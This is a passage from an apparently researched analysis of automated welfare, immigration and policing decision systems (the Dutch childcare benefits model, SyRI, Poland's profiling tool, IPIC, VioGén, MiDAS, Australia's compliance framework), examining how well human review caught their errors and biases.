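The first comparison covers a single run of the model and ranks people by score, so it includes some people officials never reviewed. The second covers actual reviews, but its data on all recipients come from one run in the middle of each year. Toeslagen could not recover the indicator data for 2013 and 2014.

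Neither comparison isolates the effect of nationality, income or single parenthood. The ministry points out that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments, which explains part of the pattern. It also accepts that it cannot rule out bias.

Toeslagen removed the nationality indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, but in 2019 people without Dutch nationality were still nearly five times as common among the highest scores as among everyone else. Income and family situation may account for some of that difference. But the model had also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which Toeslagen had described as a way to determine how long someone had been in the country. The median age of the number was two years among the people reviewed and 28 years among all recipients.

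The model did not penalise a second nationality, although some accounts of the affair say it did. A person with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality scored the same as one with only Dutch nationality. Staff did look up nationalities in their own fraud investigations, and may sometimes have looked up second nationalities too. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that both the model's use of nationality and these lookups were unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the ministry.

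### The fraud blacklist

The tax authority kept a separate register of suspected fraud, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), which became known as a blacklist. Employees at Toeslagen's fraud desk chose by hand which tip-offs and other signals to enter. The tax authority switched the register off in February 2020 because it breached the GDPR in several respects.

According to the Ministerie van Financiën, FSV had no automatic connection to the risk classification model, but Toeslagen trained the model partly on cases from FSV's predecessor when it built the model in 2013. About half the people in FSV were also on a monitoring list, though the ministry could not explain why some were and others weren't. Officials reviewed every new application or change from anyone on that list, and Toeslagen used the results to train the model.

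More checks gave officials more chances to find a fault, and the findings then made similar people look riskier. In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe call this a runaway feedback loop because it amplifies its own effects. People stayed on the monitoring list for 4.8 years on average. The loop was severe for those caught in it, but the model seldom put people there. By Toeslagen's count, 774 of the 26,054 childcare reviews ended with the parent on the list.

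In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that group fraud investigations had not used the model. Four months later, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) corrected this. A screening team that helped to launch those investigations had attached the model's risk scores to its assessments and could pass them on to investigators. Colleagues looking for fraud might therefore have seen the mother's score, even though the official who reviewed her application did not know it.

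Labels without an explanation caused problems later in the process. Enbergs and colleagues describe a checkbox named "1x1", which marked a case as needing further assessment. Staff at the debt collection centre had been misinformed about it and took it as proof of fraud, so they refused personal payment plans to people whose cases were marked.

### What officials, politicians and judges did

Much of the harm did not depend on an algorithm. Officials reclaimed whole benefits over small shortfalls because Toeslagen read the law that way, regardless of how the file had reached them. Amnesty International reports that the tax authority also assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence by default when officials had labelled parents as fraudsters and the parents owed more than €3,000. These parents lost the right to repay in affordable instalments. In the mother's case, a €100 shortfall could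 produce an €11,000 debt, and the size of that debt could then count as evidence of her bad faith.

Officials also investigated groups. From 2013 a tax authority team known as CAF looked for childcare agencies and other intermediaries it suspected of organising fraud, and Toeslagen could then review all the parents who used them. Officials also used nationality as a search term. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they decided, without a model's recommendation, to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

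The courts could have stopped the strict recoveries but for years did not. The Council of State, the Netherlands' highest court for such disputes, also advises on bills. It had warned that the benefits law needed a hardship clause to prevent grave injustices, but the government left the clause out. When cases came before it, the Council nevertheless upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law and overturned lower-court rulings that took a milder one. It did not rule until October 2019 that Toeslagen could decide how much to reclaim and had to keep the consequences proportionate.

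The court had changed its interpretation of the law while the law itself stayed the same, and legal scholars still disagree over whether the statute or the interpretation is more to blame. The distinction made no practical difference to an official reviewing a file in 2016, because the highest court had ruled that he could not reclaim only €100, whatever the statute allowed.

Parliament helped create this climate. After the Bulgarian fraud, it unanimously passed a tougher anti-fraud law, although the state secretary for finance had warned that a rigid policy could hurt innocent people. Most members who spoke wanted even stricter rules. In 2017 the National Ombudsman called the treatment of 232 families disproportionately harsh, but only a few members pursued the matter, and the government kept information from them.

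*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of the parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service, concludes that the cabinet and parliament fell short, the agencies acted unlawfully and the judiciary failed to protect people. Laws and agencies had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes. The report also criticises the "business cases" in which agencies justified the cost of looking for fraud by the money they expected to recover, which gave them a reason to find fraud where there was none. The sharing of unsubstantiated risk scores is one of the many failures it identifies. It warns that the patterns behind the affair are still in place, and recommends a right to personal contact with the government and, eventually, abolishing the benefits system.

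### Would an explanation have helped?

This record makes it hard to see human review as the remedy. Officials at Toeslagen were involved in choosing the indicators, reviewing the files, entering names in FSV and refusing payment plans, and they made some of the worst decisions themselves.

One response is that the officials didn't know why the files they reviewed had been flagged. Amnesty International argues that a system obstructs accountability when its users can't see how it works. It wants the government to give the people affected meaningful information about decisions, even when an official takes part in them. An official who could see that nationality had raised the mother's score might have objected years before the data protection authority did. An official who knew which fact looked wrong could have asked her about it, and she could have answered. The ministry now says that the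 specialists who build such models need regular feedback from the officials who handle the cases, but officials can hardly give it if they don't know why the model flagged a case.

The opposing argument is that the official did not need to know why the mother's file was flagged. He had to establish whether she met the legal conditions, and her risk score was not evidence either way. Withholding the score may have protected her, because a high one could have tempted him to look for a reason to refuse. (Toeslagen's system did file these tasks under "high risk", so he may have suspected her without having anything to test that suspicion against.) And if he found the missing €100, knowing why the model had picked her file would not have changed what Toeslagen expected him to do.

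*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* offers an imperfect test by comparing the model's childcare selections with a "high benefit, high risk" stream, for which Toeslagen picked claims above a certain yearly amount. That criterion was easy to understand, yet officials treated those parents no more gently. They telephoned the parent or a third party, such as the childcare provider, in 77 of 600 high-benefit cases, against 96 of 600 for the model's selections. When a reply was missing or incomplete, they sent reminders in 14 of 197 high-benefit cases, against 71 of 221. The recovery operation later recognised about 29 percent of the parents in each group as victims, excluding parents whom the researchers had sampled because they were victims.

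The study examined procedure and did not judge whether the individual decisions were right. An official also learns much less from knowing that a claim is large than from knowing which part of it looks wrong. Still, the results suggest that the unexplained score was not the main cause of the harshness. A good explanation could have spared parents some pointless requests for documents and exposed the use of nationality sooner. But until Toeslagen and the Council of State allowed officials to treat small shortfalls as minor, it could not have helped the mother who was €100 short.

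### Victims and compensation

The number of victims varies by source and date. The 2020 parliamentary investigation found that Toeslagen had wrongly treated about 26,000 parents as frauds. By mid-2021, 42,000 people had come forward, according to Amnesty International, and NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that 44,000 ultimately received compensation. The government had at first expected a few thousand. Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000.

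The risk classification model had selected only a minority of the 44,000 victims. It selected the childcare files of 20,022 people, and by the time Toeslagen published its count in January 2024, the recovery operation had recognised 4,451 of them as victims, about a tenth of the 44,000. Some of these recognitions were provisional and followed only a light check.

Even the larger figure is now in doubt. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven closely involved sources and internal emails and memos, reported that at least 20,000 of the people compensated were not victims (summarised by NL Times). The government had recognised these parents as victims because Toeslagen had supposedly stopped their benefits without first sending a letter giving them a chance to respond. Officials warned from the start that many of the parents had received one. Earlier in 2026 the government's audit service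 confirmed that records of the letters existed and found no reason to doubt their accuracy.

The ministry did not explicitly deny the report. It replied that nobody could say how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file, and that it had chosen to believe parents because people widely assumed the records were incomplete. That choice is understandable, since Toeslagen had believed parents too little for years. But if NRC's sources are right, successive state secretaries knew about the letter records and prevented the officials who assessed the claims from using them, so these officials, too, were deciding files without information the government already had.

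## SyRI: when the system only chooses whom to investigate

Toeslagen's officials decided whether parents kept their benefit, whereas SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system that a court stopped in February 2020, only picked out people for possible investigation by public bodies. Any decision about their money came later, from an official who had looked into the case. On paper, SyRI had more human review than Robodebt, because an analyst checked every match before it left the ministry and an investigator was supposed to look into it afterwards. The government relied on these checks in court and lost, although the court did not find that the checks had failed.

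### From pooled records to a risk report

SyRI stands for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or risk indication system. According to The Hague District Court, two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, agreed on a joint project and asked the minister of social affairs to apply SyRI. They then sent their records to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debts, pensions and health insurance, and the court found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that the list left out.

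The foundation replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes and ran the records through a risk model. Each indicator was worth points, with more for less probable circumstances. A total above a fixed threshold produced a "potential hit". The government called this a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, and published only a few examples of indicators. One was a couple who live together but are registered at different addresses, which can increase their benefits. Another was a bank balance that grows steeply within a year.

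The foundation then put the names back on the hits and sent all its data about them to the ministry. Analysts at the ministry's labour inspectorate judged which hits were worth investigating. The minister sent risk reports on those hits to the agencies in the project. The reports could stay in a register for two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for them. The agencies told the ministry what came of each report so that it could adjust the model.

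Nobody had to tell people that the register contained a report about them. The ministry announced the start of each project in the Government Gazette, and people could ask whether there was a report about them, but they had little reason to ask unless they already suspected there was one.

### What the analysts could check

The MP Kathalijne Buitenweg repeatedly questioned Tamara van Ark, the state secretary for social affairs, about SyRI. In their first exchange (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2018), Van Ark explained that the ministry checked whether a striking difference between records had an explanation, and issued a risk report only if it found none. She stressed that a risk report was not proof of an offence and could not justify a sanction by itself.

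The analysts could remove matches they could explain from the records, but they could not establish that anyone had committed fraud. Suppose a man receives social assistance as a single person while the tax authority pays him a healthcare allowance for a married couple, a mismatch like one the government gave the court as an example. An analyst who sees that his divorce became final three weeks ago can conclude that the allowance is out of date and drop the case. But if he and his wife have separated without divorcing, the records may look the same as if she still lived with him and he was hiding it. Someone has to talk to him or visit to find out.

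The analysts were also badly placed to find people the model had missed. According to the court, the human check covered false negatives as well as false positives. But the foundation forwarded only the data connected with the hits, so it is hard to see how an analyst could have noticed an offender who was not among them. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) point out in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* that the government kept the analysts' method secret, along with the risk model and the matching algorithm.

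### What SyRI found

Public bodies launched five projects under the SyRI legislation, two in Rotterdam and one each in Eindhoven, Haarlem and Capelle aan den IJssel. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* reports that they carried out only two, and cites research by the newspaper de Volkskrant that none had detected new fraud. DutchNews.nl (2020) reports the newspaper's finding more cautiously, saying it was "unclear" whether SyRI had found any. In Rotterdam, the system flagged 1,263 addresses (The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court and it lost*), and in 2019 the mayor ended an experiment in one neighbourhood because it "went too far".

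The Capelle project is the best documented. SyRI produced 137 risk reports there, which led the ministry to give the local team 41 addresses. As far as Van Ark could trace, SyRI did not lead the team to investigate any of them.

The explanations for this differ. The project's final report, VNG's *Kwetsbare buurten in Capelle aan den IJssel* (2018), describes a delay because the foundation could not process Capelle and Eindhoven at the same time. The team therefore started without SyRI, using what its members already knew and their "professional intuition". In Buitenweg and Van Ark (2019), the state secretary instead blamed data fields with the wrong contents. A draft of the project report, which the MP quoted in Buitenweg and Van Ark (2020), said the signals mostly repeated information that agencies already had or that was out of date. The final version left out the statement that SyRI had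 led to no investigations, and the state secretary could not find out why.

Some accounts of SyRI cite a different figure from Capelle, that 62 of 113 investigated cases turned out to involve no violation. Van Ark told parliament that the agencies had picked those 113 files in an ordinary joint project, without SyRI, so the figure does not measure SyRI's false alarms. The ministry has since destroyed the data, as the law required to protect privacy, so no one can now judge the quality of the 137 risk reports or the analysts' work.

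The government reported better results from projects that predated the legislation. Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2015) lists 21 projects between 2008 and 2014 that used the same technique and brought in about €22 million. More than half of that was tax assessments and fines, and about a fifth was benefit recoveries, terminations and related fines. But these projects also sent teams of inspectors into neighbourhoods, and the ministry did not separate the matching's contribution from what the teams would have found without it.

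### Why the court struck down the legislation

Several civil society groups sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if the law allows it, the interference is necessary for a legitimate purpose such as the country's economic wellbeing, and it strikes a fair balance between that purpose and the harm to the people affected.

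The court accepted much of the government's case. It agreed that benefit fraud was a serious problem and that the state should use new technology against it. It did not require proof in advance that SyRI worked, and it did not consider risk profiles unlawful in themselves.

The government also argued that the legislation contained enough safeguards. It pointed out that an agency had to examine any discrepancy before making a decision with legal consequences. The claimants replied that nobody intervened meaningfully before the ministry issued a risk report, and that merely removing false positives did not count as meaningful intervention.

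The court could not settle what kind of system SyRI was, because the government would not disclose the model or its indicators. It could not verify the claims that the model was a "simple decision tree" and that the inspectorate had validated it. Someone with a risk report against them would have had the same difficulty, since they could hardly argue that an indicator was misleading or misapplied without knowing what it was.

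Because of the secrecy, the court also could not rule out discrimination. The government confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court did not think this was necessarily unlawful, but it saw a real risk that the system would make connections based on poverty or an immigration background. The government cited the analysts' check as one of the safeguards against errors. The court found the check insufficient because how analysts made the final selection was not public, the people affected learned nothing about it, and the data protection authority supervised the system only in general terms and afterwards.

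Each agency judged whether its own records were necessary for a project, but no independent body checked beforehand what the combined records would reveal. The labour inspectorate sat on the steering group that advised the minister on projects, could take part in a project itself, and employed the analysts who made the final selection. The court could not tell whether the inspectorate kept these roles separate enough. An analyst has less reason to reject a match if their own organisation wants cases to investigate.

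The court therefore concluded that the SyRI legislation was too opaque and too hard to verify to strike a fair balance, and so breached Article 8. The court did not find that human review had failed. The judgment contains no figures on how many false matches the analysts removed, and no assessment of how they handled any individual case. The analysts may have been careful, but nobody outside the ministry could check, so the court could not treat their work as an adequate safeguard.

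The government justified the secrecy by saying that fraudsters would adapt their behaviour if they knew the indicators. This is a fair concern, at least for indicators that are easy to avoid. The court did not order the government to publish its models, and it left room for "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". It did not specify any, but one might be an independent inspector with full access to the model and a sample of the analysts' decisions.

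### What the court left open on Article 22

The claimants also argued that a risk report was an automated decision of the kind that Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. The court agreed in part, holding that a risk report was not intended to have legal effects but did have a similarly significant effect on a person's private life, even if no investigation or sanction followed. Agencies could use the report for months, and the person might never know it existed.

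The court then declined to decide whether SyRI met the GDPR's definition of automated decision-making, or whether one of the exceptions applied. It didn't need to, because it was judging the legislation under Article 8 of the Convention, where the effect of a risk report counted towards the seriousness of the interference. The judgment therefore doesn't establish whether the analysts' check took SyRI outside Article 22. In a later case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice considered when a score can itself be a decision.

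### Reviewing only the people a system flags

Even a well-documented check by capable officials is limited if they see only the cases a system selects. In this invented example, an agency screens 100,000 households, of which 2,000 are committing fraud. Its tool flags 5,000 for investigation.

| | Committing fraud | Not committing fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,200 | 5,000 |
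| Not flagged | 1,200 | 93,800 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The tool helps the agency's investigators find eight times as many offenders as they would by choosing the same number of households at random, because 16 percent of flagged households are committing fraud, compared with 2 percent of all households. But 84 percent of the households they investigate have done nothing wrong.

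If the officials never make a mistake, they clear all 4,200 innocent households and identify all 800 offenders among the flagged files, but they never see the 1,200 offenders the tool did not flag. If each innocent household flagged and each offender missed counts as an error, the tool has made 5,400 errors and the officials have corrected 4,200. Their catch rate, the share of wrong automated results that reviewers correct, is 78 percent, and reviewing the flagged files more carefully cannot raise it.

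Real officials make mistakes. If they wrongly penalise one in twenty of the 4,200 innocent households they investigate, 210 households are harmed. That error rate is modest for a reviewer, but it affects many households because the tool flags so many innocent ones.

Much of this would not appear in the agency's records. They would show 800 proven cases of fraud, all in households of the kind the tool flags. Using these results to improve the tool could create a feedback loop like the one at Toeslagen. To learn what fraud it is missing, the agency has to investigate some households that the tool did not flag. A random sample of 1,000 of these households would contain about 13 offenders on average, enough to show that the tool misses many people but too few to say much about who they are.

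Using the tool only in poor neighbourhoods would distort the figures further. Fraudsters in richer areas would not be counted among the 1,200 missed offenders, because the agency would never have screened their households.

### The cost of being investigated

A correct final decision does not undo the investigation for the 4,200 innocent households, who still have to find old bank statements, explain who sleeps in the house and worry about next month's rent. In Capelle, the team announced its home visits by letter, showed identification and asked permission to enter. These are sensible precautions, but people who depend on the agency for their income may not feel free to refuse.

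The union FNV collected accounts from benefit claimants about a different tool, a fraud scorecard that Dutch municipalities used. The claimants described feeling anxious, humiliated and hunted, and FNV found that fear of losing their income soon led people to give in to whatever officials demanded. People who contact a union about a fraud check have probably had a worse experience than most, so the accounts don't show how common these reactions are.

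There is still a case for using the tool to select households. An agency with 5,000 investigations to carry out has to choose someone, and in the example, choosing at random would find only 100 offenders and subject 4,900 innocent households to investigation, compared with 4,200 under the tool. Sparing those 700 households is a benefit, but the tool concentrates the burden on people who share the characteristics it selects for, and they may be investigated repeatedly.

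### Rotterdam and Sweden

Rotterdam also had its own welfare model, separate from SyRI. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked about 30,000 people on social assistance by their estimated risk, and officials called in some of those with high scores. The model used 315 characteristics, including age, gender, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions of the person. The city stopped using it after its audit office warned of biased results. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and published their tests of it in 2023.

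Rotterdam is an awkward example for anyone who hopes that human judgment will balance a machine's, because a caseworker's opinion of how someone presented themselves could affect that person's score. A later investigator who trusted colleagues more than computers would not have known that the score already reflected a colleague's opinion.

The Swedish social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used machine learning to select claims for investigation, including claims by parents who had stayed at home with a sick child. In November 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the system disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree. They could examine wrongful flags because a government inspectorate had data on randomly chosen claims as well as flagged ones. The agency in the invented example lacked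 that comparison.

Like the Dutch government, Försäkringskassan had refused to reveal how its system worked because it said this would help people cheat. Sweden's data protection authority opened an inspection in 2025. Försäkringskassan stopped using the system during the inspection, and the authority closed the case because there was no longer a running system to examine. It did not decide whether the system's earlier flagging of claimants was legal.

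### Dutch data sharing after SyRI

The Dutch government did not appeal against the SyRI judgment. One reason, State Secretary Van Ark wrote in Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), was that SyRI had not proved effective. She wanted to develop a new instrument and said other risk-based supervision and the joint investigation teams would continue.

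They could continue because the court had set aside only the provisions specific to SyRI. It left in place the section of the law that lets agencies pool data to fight fraud, which was the basis for the 113 ordinary files in Capelle. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that the immediate effects of the judgment were limited. The judgment also removed SyRI's safeguards, such as the two-year limit on keeping risk reports, because they were in the provisions that the court set aside. Agencies that shared data without SyRI had never had to follow those safeguards, although the GDPR still applied.

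A newer law, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, took effect on 1 March 2025 but does not replace SyRI. It covers four existing partnerships, which deal with organised crime, money laundering and complex problems involving both care and safety (Government of the Netherlands, *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act*, 2024). The act has its own safeguards, some of which the government specified by decree (Raad van State, 2024).

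The clearest change from SyRI is that under the new act, according to Computable, people receive a notification when the organisations exchange their data. The SyRI legislation did not require one. Parliament also passed a companion act, Staatsblad's *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), to ensure that it is involved before the government designates further partnerships.

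In the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, Boris Dittrich of the liberal party D66 called the act a great step forward from the original bill, but the party Volt voted against it. FNV and the National Client Council, which represents people on benefits, fear that the act will lead to new scandals like the childcare benefits affair.

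## Officials who may overrule the system but rarely do, or cannot

SyRI's analysts could drop a match, but nobody outside the Dutch ministry knows how often they did. Poland's labour ministry did count how often staff overruled a different tool, which job centres used from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three categories. The counsellors who ran the tool could change the category it produced, and did so in 0.58 percent of cases, according to 2015 ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

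That share is an override rate, the proportion of all automated results that human reviewers change. The rate alone can't show whether the tool was nearly always right or the counsellors had given up checking it. Knowing what a counsellor had to do to disagree with the tool helps in interpreting the rate.

### Poland: 24 questions in five minutes

The tool scored answers to 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers, such as the person's age, education and length of unemployment, from existing records. A counsellor asked the other 16 questions in an interview and ticked standard answers. The software then added up the points and assigned the person a category meant to reflect their "employment potential".

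About a third of unemployed people ended up in the lowest category, which excluded them from all regular job centre programmes. They were eligible for two optional schemes, but job centres hardly ever ran them. People had no right to appeal against their category, so for most of them the counsellor was the only person who could correct it.

To change a category, counsellors had to spend time typing a justification, which the ministry could inspect. An on-screen warning, highlighted in green, reminded them that the system recorded every change.

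Counsellors had little time for either. In 2014 each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. Interviews averaged 5.2 minutes that December, and in 2015 more than two thirds took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask.

Counsellors knew they could change the result, because 49.3 percent of them had done it at least once. But 0.58 percent of an average caseload is only one or two people. The training materials may also have narrowed when counsellors thought they should step in. They taught counsellors that they could change a category if someone's attitude didn't seem to match their answers, which treats an override mainly as a defence against people who give false answers.

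The override rate understates how much the counsellors influenced the results. Homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers to a question about what made it difficult for the person to take up work. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person who seemed to lack only an address, and poor "self-presentation" for one who was dirty. Staff at the same office also said they made sure such people ended up in the lowest category whatever their score.

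The unemployed person being interviewed couldn't object to any of this, because the ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of answers in case people tried to outsmart the tool. Counsellors therefore used a good deal of judgment while entering the data, where they didn't have to justify it. A counsellor who felt sorry for someone could presumably have ticked more favourable answers instead of using the override. Poland stopped using the tool in 2019, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020).

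### The Home Office: reasons for rejecting, none for accepting

The UK Home Office uses the Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool to recommend which cases and immigration actions officials should consider next. Officials accept or reject each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about the tool. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

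Requiring officials to explain rejections but not acceptances can make them more likely to accept the system's recommendations, even if nobody tells them to. Suppose an official receives 40 recommendations a day and needs eight minutes to explain each rejection. Rejecting ten would add 80 minutes of writing, time the official could spend on the backlog by accepting them instead.

ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator, sets out the Home Office's response to the same requests. The Home Office says that IPIC only makes recommendations and that the department encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. It has no targets for how many they accept or reject. Accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, because a member of staff still has to enter it in the main casework system. The department says it checks a random sample of the tool's data and rules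 every year.

This is a general defence of the tool and doesn't address the unequal duty to give reasons. Having no target for acceptances also doesn't remove the pressure Privacy International describes, which comes from casework targets and backlogs.

The two sides also disagree about how much IPIC's recommendations can affect people. The Home Office says that IPIC prioritises cases and doesn't recommend whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International found references in the training materials to deportations, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens can stay in the UK. The regulator accepted the department's description, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of the documents and didn't examine how officials use the tool. Neither Privacy International's article nor the department's reply gives the share of recommendations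 that officials reject, so this evidence covers the tool's design but not its effect.

Asking officials to explain why they reject a recommendation is reasonable. Their explanations can show the people who maintain the tool what it gets wrong, and they create a record when an official sets results aside out of favouritism. Poland's ministry made a similar argument for its tool, presenting it as a way to prevent arbitrary decisions by front-line staff.

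But an official can also accept a recommendation out of prejudice, or without reading the file, and the record won't show it. An organisation that represents people in immigration detention says officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations "without any reasons given". Privacy International published the organisation's statement with its complaint to a UK regulator. When officials give no reasons, a lawyer challenging the decision has no stated reasoning to dispute.

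Requiring officials to give reasons for accepting the tool's recommendations as well as rejecting them would remove the imbalance, but they would have less time for each case, and some would paste the same sentence into every acceptance. Dropping the requirement for rejections instead would take less work, but the department would lose its best source of information about the tool's mistakes.

### Spain: police and the risk level

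Spain's VioGén system helps police decide how to protect women who report violence by a partner or former partner. A police officer fills in a questionnaire, and a formula weights the answers to estimate the risk that the man will attack again. At the lowest risk levels, officers check on the woman discreetly from time to time, and at the highest they give her an alarm button, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

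Officers can raise a woman's risk level if they think she is in more danger than the formula suggests. A 2014 study found that they kept the computed level in 95 percent of cases. Their override rate of 5 percent was nearly nine times the Polish rate, but readers cannot tell from that figure whether officers raised the level for the right women.

Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) repeats the 95 percent figure from the 2014 study. The figure was already eight years old when the audit appeared, so it is weak evidence of what officers do today. Eticas, which audits algorithms, had offered the interior ministry a free and confidential internal audit, but the ministry never took up the offer. Eticas therefore worked without access to the system's data and studied the experiences of women who had been through the system, together with lawyers and support organisations.

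Eticas infers from the 95 percent figure that officers are delegating their decision to the system. In one passage, the audit also gives the figure as 95 percent of officers instead of 95 percent of cases, which would be a much stronger claim. The two measures can differ widely. In Poland, half the counsellors had changed a category at some point, but more than 99 percent of the categories were left unchanged.

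Eticas cites research suggesting that officers become less willing to question the result when they have more to do. This is the better evidence that they sometimes accept it for reasons other than agreement. The formula is no more accurate in busy weeks, so if officers raise fewer levels in those weeks, they are probably missing some women whose level they would otherwise have raised.

The women themselves couldn't tell the police why a low risk rating was wrong if they didn't know they had been given one. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* found that only 35 percent of the women interviewed knew their risk level, and that 80 percent reported problems with VioGén. The sample wasn't representative, as the auditors acknowledge in a text carried by the AI Incident Database.

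The auditors want officers to intervene more, but they warn in the same text that officers without clear instructions on when to change a level could let their own biases influence it, so that a woman's protection would depend on which officer took her report.

### Michigan: wrong findings with and without an investigator

The Polish and Spanish figures do not show how many of the unchanged results were wrong. Michigan's record is unusually informative because the state's unemployment agency later rechecked its old cases. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud and assess penalties. MiDAS decided some cases alone and passed others to staff.

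After an outcry over false accusations, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed all the fraud findings that people had not appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency first decided the case | Fraud findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

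Accounts of MiDAS often give an error rate of 93 percent. That figure comes from an early stage of the review, when the state had checked 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them (Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*). The completed review of computer-only findings lowered the rate to 85 percent, which is the better figure but still high.

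The comparison can't establish that investigators cut the error rate in half, because the two groups of cases were different to begin with. The agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random, and the ones it passed on may have been stronger or weaker than the rest. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) mentions that these cases also involved contact with the claimant. If the findings in them were more accurate, the claimant's explanation may have contributed more than the investigator's judgment.

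Another problem is that the review covered only people who had received a penalty, so the table omits anyone an investigator cleared at the time.

Michigan's figures could fit investigators who catch most of the computer's errors or investigators who catch none. Suppose the computer suspects 100 people of fraud, 85 of them innocent, and investigators clear 73 of the 85. They have caught 86 percent of the errors, but 12 of the 27 remaining findings (44 percent) are wrong. If only 44 of the 100 are innocent and investigators clear nobody, 44 percent of the findings are again wrong, but investigators have caught no errors.

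A reversal also doesn't always mean the person owed nothing. The agency says most people whose cases were reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency was judging its own decisions, under some pressure to be generous.

Almost 10,000 fraud findings that an investigator had handled were later overturned on review. At the time of an interim count in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72 percent of those reversals, the original finding came from averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter.

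This is Robodebt's mistake over a shorter period, and it made people appear to have hidden wages in weeks when they had earned nothing. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the method. The agency now reverses such findings unless the employer supplies a weekly breakdown. It often struggles to get one, so a few of the people it cleared may in fact have been hiding earnings.

Another 15 percent of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and got new information. In 7.5 percent, the information had arrived after the original decision and was already on file. The investigators had the authority to reach a different result, but many were working from an average that the agency accepted as proof. The agency stopped using the computer to decide fraud cases in August 2015. Its staff now make every finding and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information.

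### Australia: a judgment the computer process left out

Officials in Poland, Spain and Michigan could at least have reached a different result. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, the law called for a judgment that the process didn't reliably include. The framework penalises people on income support who don't meet conditions such as attending job agency appointments, with penalties ranging from suspending a payment to cancelling it.

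One of the legal powers to reduce or cancel payments is discretionary, so an official has to consider the person's circumstances before deciding whether to use it. A man who missed his appointments because he was looking after a dying parent, for example, might keep his payment. If the computer goes straight from a recorded failure to a cancellation, no official considers his circumstances.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2025 that cancellations under this power were not lawful, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance Program* (2026). The Ombudsman also found that the department's quality checks missed the error, and that after it was identified, the department took a significant time to pause the cancellations.

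The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the computer system in the same year and found the framework "overly reliant on automated processing", which often failed to allow for discretion or for a person's vulnerability. Staff had made up for this with informal workarounds and exceptions written into the code. Deloitte also found no reliable way to trace the system's rules back to the law. Someone could therefore confirm that a cancellation followed the software's rules and still not know whether it was legal.

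Deloitte's first urgent recommendation was to stop the system from sending benefit cancellations to Services Australia, which pays the benefits, when the department's secretary had decided to pause cancellations. During Robodebt, Colleen Taylor saw the error but lacked the authority to stop the programme. The secretary, as the department's most senior official, had the authority to pause cancellations but apparently couldn't rely on the software to implement that decision.

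The scale of the problem is disputed. Deloitte gave a detected error rate of 0.01 percent. The Antipoverty Centre's *Second damning report in two weeks exposes government's wilful negligence* calls this figure misleading because it leaves out suspensions. The campaign group counted nearly 350,000 suspensions in the first quarter of 2025, affecting more than 280,000 of the roughly 800,000 people who had requirements to meet. An error rate can also miss cancellations that match every date and fact on file but were made without anyone considering whether they were fair.

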